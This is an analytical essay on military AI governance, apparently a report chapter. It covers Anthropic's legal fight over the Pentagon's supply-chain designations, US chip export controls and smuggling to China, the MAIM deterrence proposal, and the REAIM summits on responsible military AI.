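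Anthropic wanted to exclude lethal autonomous warfare whatever the Pentagon's policy was, while OpenAI's weapons clause excludes only what that policy already rules out. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so the clause may exclude very little, and it would exclude even less if the department relaxed the directive. The surveillance term is closer to Anthropic's position, although the word "intentional" leaves room for data that an agency gathers incidentally.

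Google's later contract falls somewhere between the two. It bars domestic mass surveillance and requires "appropriate human oversight and control" for autonomous weapons. That requirement resembles the directive's wording, so a weapon that passed the Pentagon's review would probably satisfy the contract too.

The Pentagon's list of suppliers for classified networks in May 2026 also included Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Less is publicly known about their terms. Hegseth's January memorandum required the lawful-use clause in their contracts as well, and he had told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Unlike the model developers, Amazon and Microsoft mainly supply the cloud that other companies' models run on, so a limit in their contracts could affect several models at once.

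Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which the press later published. The charge has some merit, because the weapons clause closely follows existing policy. But OpenAI also said that it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and cleared engineers involved, which could give it more insight into how the models are used than any contract clause would. According to Lin's order, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Anthropic's stricter limits therefore depended on the customer's honesty, as Google's do.

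### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California over the first designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth, and in Washington over the second. Congress passed the laws behind the two designations to keep compromised technology out of government systems, but each defines the danger differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
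| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, Judges Katsas and Rao; Judge Henderson dissenting |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

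Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the first definition, because the company had openly insisted on contract terms and nobody had shown that it meant to sabotage anything. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps and that its reasons did not make sense. By then the government had largely abandoned its original claim that Anthropic could access and disable a deployed model. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

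Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a fair hearing beforehand. She relied heavily on the government's conduct. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", while Michael kept negotiating with a company he had just described as hostile. From April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, in sensitive government work. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers but objected to the penalties it had added.

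The appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the second designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) rejected all of Anthropic's challenges.

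Katsas's reasoning depends on the word "manipulate". Anthropic deliberately shapes how its product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the second law does not require a bad motive. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that the company acted with "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Because the second law refers to "any person", he could also distinguish Lin's ruling, which concerned adversaries, without saying that she was wrong about the first law.

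To explain why Claude's refusals endangered national security, the majority said the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a system built on Claude might fail when forces needed it. The majority cited government users whose requests Claude had declined and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

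Lin's order makes both pieces of evidence look weaker. The known refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute about the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor. The record before Lin did not establish what the executive had questioned. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

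The courts also disagree about what Anthropic can do. Lin described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both descriptions can be true, because Anthropic cannot alter a model the Pentagon has already installed but could train the next one to refuse more. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, which should expose most new refusals. Tests can't cover every situation in a war, though, so some risk of an unexpected refusal remains, as it does with OpenAI's and Google's models.

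Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law with hostile acts such as foreign sabotage in mind, and she warned that any contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats that worried it.

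The wording partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But if "manipulate" covers any deliberate design choice, every supplier does it, and the definition no longer separates risky suppliers from safe ones. Suppliers are then protected only by the requirement that the secretary find the exclusion necessary and less intrusive measures unavailable. The majority accepted Hegseth's findings on both. It also treated the Pentagon's failure to hear Anthropic first as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. That reasoning apparently lets a secretary who has already decided skip the hearing, on the grounds that it would not have changed the decision.

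### Where the two rulings leave Anthropic

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. It cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott, and Trump's government-wide ban is also blocked. A defence contractor may therefore use Claude for its civilian customers. By mid-October there had been no further action in the California case, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic claims the Washington designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

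On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, the company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

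That is a difficult position to defend after a ruling that lets the Pentagon exclude an American supplier that has no bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the court is willing to overrule such panels, but they are little evidence of how often it declines to. The case was still open in late November.

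### The strongest case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how the country fights, a democratic objection that Microsoft also faced. The majority agreed that balancing the risks of constrained and unconstrained AI is up to the president and the secretary. A supplier's limits also become hard to apply once fighting starts. For example, someone has to decide whether a drone that loses its radio link and continues to its target is waging "autonomous warfare", and the military does not want to negotiate the answer with a software company.

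The practical argument for excluding Anthropic is also stronger than it first appears. Letting the $200 million agreement lapse would not have removed Claude from the Pentagon, because other contractors build it into their products. If officials honestly believed that Claude might refuse a lawful order at a bad moment, they had reason to look for Claude in those products too.

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows where its models fail. Whether a model can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is a technical question, and being elected doesn't qualify someone to answer it. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits in 2025 and cleared the company for classified work while they applied. Anthropic was also willing to lose the contract. It asked to be free to decline two kinds of work, which is much less than a veto over military operations, because the military could carry them out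 with another company's model.

The disagreement is partly about who bears the risk of error. Soldiers may die if Claude refuses when it should act, while acting when it should refuse may kill civilians or let an agency build files on people it had no reason to watch. The Pentagon worries more about Claude refusing wrongly, and Anthropic worries more about it acting wrongly. Neither has published data that would let outsiders compare how often each error occurs.

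Even someone who thinks the Pentagon should have the final say on use has reason to object to the punishment. Amodei's emails gave officials a supplier's own account of what its product could not do, which governments struggle to obtain. Anthropic then lost its contract and its access to the defence market. The next supplier that finds a weakness in its model will consider that when deciding whether to disclose it. Vendors can have such concerns without raising them, so Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never done so is less reassuring than he seems to have intended.

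### A suppliers' dilemma

Anthropic's rivals may also have wanted limits. OpenAI said it had similar red lines, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A simple game shows why competing suppliers might accept all lawful uses even if each would prefer that none did.

Suppose, for illustration, that two firms can serve a military customer with a budget of 200. Having the limit in force is worth 50 to each firm because it avoids resignations, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. If both firms keep the limit, they split the budget and each gets 100 + 50 = 150. If only one keeps it, the other takes the whole contract. If both accept all lawful uses, they split the budget and each gets only 100.

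| | Rival holds the limit | Rival accepts all lawful uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds the limit** | Firm 150, rival 150 | Firm 0, rival 200 |
| **Firm accepts all lawful uses** | Firm 200, rival 0 | Firm 100, rival 100 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds, the firm earns 200 by accepting and 150 by holding. If the rival accepts, the firm earns 100 by accepting and nothing by holding. Accepting earns more in both cases, so both firms accept and get 100 each, though each would have earned 150 if both had held.

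The payoff of 150 depends on the buyer yielding when every supplier holds. A determined government might instead build its own model or go without. If the buyer yields with probability *p* and otherwise buys from neither firm, joint holding is worth 150*p* on average. This exceeds the 100 from joint acceptance only if *p* is greater than two-thirds.

Repeated contracts could help the firms cooperate. Suppose each firm holds until the other gives way, then accepts in every later round. Let *d* be the value of a contract in the next round relative to the same contract today. Holding is worth 150/(1 − *d*), and giving way is worth 200 + 100*d*/(1 − *d*). Holding is worth at least as much as giving way if *d* is at least one half. With eight suppliers, each would get 75 if all held and 25 if all accepted, but a firm that gave way alone would still get 200. The required *d* rises to about 0.71,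 so cooperation gets harder as suppliers join the market.

If a rule bars every supplier from accepting the excluded uses, both firms hold and get 150. A large enough penalty for giving way can achieve the same result. A penalty above 50 makes holding the better choice when the rival also holds, but each firm will still give way if it expects the other to. Above 100, holding is better whatever the rival does. The rule must also cover newcomers, because a single exempt supplier would restore the incentive to give way. A law prohibiting the Pentagon from using AI in these ways would remove the need to assume that the buyer yields.

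In 2026 the government moved the payoffs in the opposite direction. The zero in the table represents a lost contract, but the designation also cost Anthropic business with defence contractors. If a firm that holds alone loses another 50 from being excluded, the penalty needed to make holding the better choice in every case rises from 100 to 150.

The game leaves out the possibility that some suppliers don't value the limits at all. A company that thinks the Pentagon should decide faces no dilemma and takes the contract. The employees' brief is evidence only of its signers' views, and their employers accepted the Pentagon's terms.

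### Antitrust law and the power to compel

The suppliers could in theory escape the dilemma by agreeing to refuse together, but US antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to sell except on shared terms can violate it. A good motive is unlikely to make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument of an engineers' society that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees.

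AI companies could point out that they were not fixing prices. The Supreme Court has also protected political boycotts, as in a 1982 case in which Black residents of Mississippi boycotted white merchants to demand civil rights. But those residents were not competing sellers, and the AI companies would be refusing their customer a product that each wanted to sell. Few general counsels would want to litigate the question against a government that had already blacklisted one company.

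Companies have more freedom to lobby together, because antitrust law generally protects joint efforts to persuade lawmakers. Frontier developers could together ask Congress to write the two limits into law, though they might be sued for agreeing among themselves to impose the same limits. The Defense Production Act also allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants an antitrust defence. But the government would have to approve an agreement restricting its own armed forces.

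The same act lets the government compel companies to accept defence orders and put them ahead of other customers' orders. Lawyers disagree about whether the government could also force a developer to supply a product on terms it has never offered, or to retrain a model so that it stops refusing. If it could, it might respond to a joint refusal by ordering the firms to deliver, and each firm would then miss out on the 150 it hoped to gain from holding.

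Even if the government compelled Anthropic to cooperate, it would still depend on the company. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that states keep formidable powers over firms, while a few private companies decide what frontier AI gets built and with what safeguards. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic by signing a determination, but it would have needed Anthropic's engineers to build a version of Claude that would reliably do what Anthropic said Claude could not.

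## AI chips, China and the conflict between sales and strategic stability

Anthropic wanted to restrict how the US government used its product, whereas Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, wants to sell to China and many US officials and lawmakers want to stop it. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022 because the chips that train a chatbot can also train software that finds warships in satellite images.

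### How the controls changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, based its 2022 rule on two limits, one on a chip's computing speed and the other on how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China a chip that computed as fast as the restricted original but exchanged data more slowly, which made it legal to export.

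A year later BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400.

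In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers and capped the computing power that most of them could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

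Trump first tightened and then loosened restrictions on chip sales to China. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, which halted sales. By August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it approved the H200, which has the same total processing performance as the H100, in return for 25%. Officials apparently hoped that selling China an older generation of chips would slow its search for replacements while keeping Nvidia's best designs out of its reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

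In January 2026 BIS began to review H200 applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures, and exports to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers.

Chinese companies could comment on the conditions. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a House committee that the Commerce Department had shared its proposals with Nvidia, and that Nvidia had sought edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Teter then explained their position to US agencies. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu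 are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the edits.

Washington approved exports of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the same committee. Beijing then held many of them up. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and reportedly fears that the H200s contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they have to pass through US territory for Washington to collect its 25%. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That month Nvidia stopped shipping them without explaining why.

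The newest US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented computing power. Previously, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still use one in a Malaysian data centre, because BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H200 chips, at 15,800 TPP each. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for US-based companies.

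This rule is hard to reconcile with the H200 policy. The administration approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China itself, but now worries about a Chinese company renting 760 in Malaysia, where US officials might get some access to them. A dispute inside the government may explain the mismatch. BIS's announcement (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. BIS had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, so a court may doubt that BIS already had the power to regulate it.

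### What China is worth to Nvidia

China once accounted for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, after two rounds of export controls, Nvidia still reported $17.1 billion in revenue from China and Hong Kong, or 13% of its total.

The H20 licence requirement then cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in surplus stock and purchase commitments. By late October 2025 the company had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to Game Industry Library (2025), which summarises Nvidia's filing. Sales, counting all licensed chips of the H200's generation, recovered to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That was about 2% of the quarter's $115.8 billion revenue. For the next quarter, Nvidia assumes no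 revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

Nvidia has grown very quickly without China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule on rented computing power might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for chips. If she is right, Nvidia's commercial interest in China is mostly in having a market there once supply catches up with demand, and in not facing a Chinese competitor that has grown large in the meantime.

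### For and against selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that sales keep China dependent on American technology, while a complete ban would push it to build its own industry. He also argues that protecting Chinese chipmakers from US competition would make them stronger abroad (Head Topics, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales*, 2026). Huang has estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion, so he has an obvious interest in allowing sales, but he accepts that national security requires some limits.

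China has substitutes for Nvidia's chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C is slower but increasingly usable for national and commercial projects, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing also supports Cambricon, MetaX and Moore Threads, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) agree with Huang that US curbs speed up this work. Their agreement is weak evidence, because Global Times is a state newspaper and China wants the curbs lifted.

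Beijing's conduct in 2026 seriously weakens Huang's argument. Washington offered China access to Nvidia chips that could have made it more dependent on the company, and Beijing declined most of it. The Chinese government is protecting Huawei's home market regardless of what Washington does. However, Chinese companies kept trying to buy or rent Nvidia's chips, which they would probably not do if domestic chips were as good.

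Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States should deny AI technology to China and its allies as broadly as it can. They expect China to cheat on any AI treaty while US law holds the United States to it. Export controls avoid this problem because they don't depend on Chinese promises. Chips are a promising target because a few companies in the United States and allied countries control the supply, whereas published research spreads freely.

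Denying China chips also has a weakness, because the US lead may not last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, with US chip controls in force throughout. But this figure compares the best models on tests. Chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which may matter more than a two percent performance gap to an army that wants AI in thousands of drones and headquarters.

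For the next few years, the case for denying China AI chips is therefore stronger than the case for selling them, provided that the controls work. The long-term effect of denial is much harder to judge, because nobody can observe how quickly Huawei would have improved if the United States had kept selling.

### Smuggling and what Nvidia knew

In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the trade leaves few public records. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

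The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. US authorities began investigating it for possible smuggling in 2024, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. US officials accuse her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia's board soon rehired him at President Trump's urging, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

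In May 2025 Huang told reporters there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. In December 2026 he told senators he believed that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintains that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. That may not settle the legal question, because export law treats wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge, as The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* points out. It therefore also matters whether Nvidia deliberately avoided finding out.

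The House committee's summary of Teter's testimony suggests that Nvidia handled its own suspicions badly. The company decided in October 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed, but Teter may not have told Nvidia's other customers in South-East Asia, and some of them may have kept supplying Megaspeed. Representative Brian Mast, a Republican critic of Nvidia, said it probably had controls "like a video game chip making company", as quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

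The government's own checks have gaps too. A Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist, The Straits Times reports. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave Teter permission to ask enforcement staff about the Megaspeed investigation, but the staff replied that sharing such information would be "highly unusual".

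Nvidia will now require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking which chips a data centre has and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, far fewer than Washington approved for China in six months. Nvidia is much better placed than any ministry to build such checks, which might one day also help to verify an international agreement. But it announced the requirement on 30 November, the day before Huang faced the House committees, so the prospect of legislation probably encouraged it to act.

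Congress is considering several bills, including one that would make location tracking compulsory for AI chips and another that would give lawmakers a larger role in decisions to loosen export controls, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Compulsory tracking would suit an honest chipmaker better than a voluntary scheme, because its competitors would bear the same cost.

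### Chinese companies and the Chinese military

US officials worry about civilian buyers because China's national strategy of military–civil fusion encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, staff and facilities. Contract records are a more precise guide to which Chinese technology companies work for the military than Western descriptions, which sometimes suggest that all of them do.

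The best data come from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. At least 1,560 organisations won a contract, and 338 won more than one. State-owned defence groups and their research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners were what McFaul and colleagues call nontraditional vendors, companies that report no state ownership. About two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

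The Chinese military buys AI from many young private companies, much as the Pentagon has tried to do. The notices leave out secret contracts, and counting contracts can make a small supplier look as important as a large one. A company that reports no state ownership may still depend on the state in other ways. Even so, the data show why it is hard to sell only to civilians. A US exporter can check a buyer against a blacklist of well-known defence groups, but it is unlikely to be able to track computing power through hundreds of small firms.

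Private money is also flowing into military technology in the West. US and European defence start-ups raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024, according to an estimate cited in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper from the think-tank Chatham House. Private defence investment of all kinds exceeded $48 billion that year. Large US cloud companies spent far more, over $300 billion in 2025, on data centres and other infrastructure. Most of the computing power that a military could use is therefore being built for civilian customers.

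### How commercial rivalry can weaken stability

Rivalry between companies can make conflict between states more likely even if no company intends to build a weapon. It starts when developers bring their launches forward to beat competitors, because launching first can win customers and investors.

Testing is one of the few things competing developers can shorten. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the pressure to do so. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race and avoids disaster with probability *s*. If two teams are equally capable, one that chooses *s* = 0.8 beats one that chooses 0.9 but loses to one that chooses 0.7. Teams have a greater incentive to cut safety when each dislikes the prospect of the other winning. The model may overstate the pressure on companies,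 because customers also pay for reliability, and Abiri cites companies that say good governance speeds up their development. However, a military customer that fears falling behind may be less willing to wait.

Poorly tested models can undermine stability once armed forces rely on them. A model could misclassify an exercise as preparation for an attack and give a false warning to commanders who have only minutes to respond.

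Companies and officials also have reasons to exaggerate a rival's progress. OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as quoted by Abiri, who argues that companies use such language to escape regulation. In the late 1950s, American politicians similarly warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States expanded its missile force, and satellite photographs later showed that it had been ahead. Each government now hears about the other's AI progress partly from companies that would profit from a larger budget.

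Finally, a rival can't easily tell civilian capacity from military capacity. A satellite can photograph a data centre and its power lines but can't show whether the chips inside are used to write advertisements or plan air strikes. Political scientists call the result a security dilemma, in which one state builds for harmless reasons, another sees a threat and builds in response, and both end up less secure. Bego expects closer ties between AI companies and armed forces to deepen this distrust. Beijing's suspicion of the H200's detour is a small example, since Washington introduced the detour partly to make the sales safer.

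Good evidence supports some of these links, especially the exaggeration and the difficulty of telling civilian from military capacity. However, there is no documented case of commercial rivalry over AI leading to a military crisis.

### Whether trade restrains conflict

Supporters of trade draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that two countries that profit from each other have more to lose from a war, and that companies with customers in both will lobby against one. China's need for American chips would then give both governments a reason for restraint, because cutting China off would also hurt the United States.

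Events in the autumn of 2025 offer some support for this. After the United States extended its export blacklists to many subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that US manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, having seen how much damage the other side could do, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

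But trade has a mixed record of preventing war. Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. The political scientist Dale Copeland explains such cases by arguing that trade restrains a state whose leaders expect it to continue, but a dependent state whose leaders expect to lose supplies may decide to fight while it still can. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, months after Washington cut off its oil supply.

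On Copeland's account, US policy since 2022 has left China both dependent on American chips and unsure of getting them, which is a bad combination. Washington has allowed, restricted and then again allowed sales of successive Nvidia chips, so Chinese planners have good reason to expect another reversal. Selling older chips consistently might encourage restraint, and even a consistent ban would at least be predictable. China has so far responded by investing in substitutes and threatening countermeasures, both far short of war.

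### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep relations between states stable. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the Pentagon supplier Scale AI at the time. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. Because every state expects this, none should try.

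Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible responses to a rival's AI project. A state would begin by spying on the project and might then covertly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the site. They think the major powers can already do much of this. To make the threat safer, they want states to explain the ladder to one another, build large data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside.

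Critics doubt that AI is similar enough to nuclear weapons for the analogy to hold. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, so a state can wait until it is attacked. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, which encourages it to strike early, with poor information. In a crisis, MAIM could therefore undermine the stability that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from it.

Intelligence about a rival's AI progress is likely to be poor. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that spies may watch chips and electricity while missing a breakthrough in algorithms. Sabotage might also provoke a war while delaying the rival by only a few weeks, because a developer can keep copies of its model weights in several places and resume training elsewhere.

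Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect surveillance or exact red lines. This reasonably explains why governments might hesitate, but it is much less reassuring about preventing accidents, because two governments may disagree about which project has gone too far.

MAIM also complicates the argument for denying chips to China. If export controls work, they widen the US lead and give Beijing more reason to sabotage American projects. Selling chips narrows the lead and might reduce that incentive, but it also gives China more computing power for its own projects. Hendrycks and colleagues favour tight controls on chips partly to keep them away from terrorists, a goal that does not depend on which state is ahead.

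Most of the targets would belong to the few US companies that own the bulk of the world's AI computing power. One of these companies could provoke a foreign government by starting a large training run that the US government had not ordered and perhaps did not know about. An attack on the company's data centre might also cut off hospitals and banks that rent space on the same machines. The company would have to pay for remote sites and better security. If the US government accepted the case for openness, the company would also have to let foreign observers near its trade secrets.

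A company can't negotiate a red line with Beijing, but a government would need the company's help to explain one of its training runs. An American official could give that explanation through the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026, after getting the facts from the company.

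## The REAIM summits on responsible military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are the main attempt to get governments and companies to discuss military AI together. The Netherlands and South Korea started them in 2023 to widen a diplomatic debate that had dealt mostly with autonomous weapons. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's text, but neither endorsed the text of the third summit in February 2026.

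### Who convenes, drafts and endorses

Governments run the summits. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands, Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a delay of several months.

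The REAIM summits seem open to anyone with a professional interest, and companies attend both to share expertise and to sell their products. About 2,000 delegates from governments, businesses, civil society, universities and think tanks came to The Hague, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), and companies could show their products in a "Responsible Innovation Hub". In Seoul, industry experts spoke about what policymakers should understand about AI, while Korean companies gave demonstrations in a hotel lobby. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) notes that the exhibitors also promoted their technology.

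Companies have much less influence over the texts. Government representatives agreed on the 2023 text among themselves. An expert commission that the Dutch government set up contributed to the 2024 text, and Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), advised on the 2026 process. The Dutch and Korean governments' accounts mention companies as guests, speakers and exhibitors, but not as drafters.

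The rules on endorsement also favour states. The 2023 Call to Action invited "all stakeholders worldwide" to join (REAIM, 2023). The 2024 Blueprint for Action invited states to "join" and welcomed companies and others to "support and associate with" it (REAIM, 2024). Associating with a text gives a company some good publicity but no vote on the next one. The list of endorsers in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) contains 45 states and no companies.

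### From dialogue to procedures

The three texts became more specific over time. In the Call to Action, states mostly agreed that they had a lot to learn. They conceded that they could not fully anticipate how AI would affect military affairs and promised to keep talking. They said they were involving companies because AI develops mainly in the civilian world. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that human rights experts and academics complained that the text was not legally binding and ignored concerns such as AI-guided drones.

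The Blueprint set out principles and named five uses of AI that deserve particular attention: weapons, systems that support decisions in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It also called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already used very similar wording in a 2022 working paper, quoted in SIPRI (2025).

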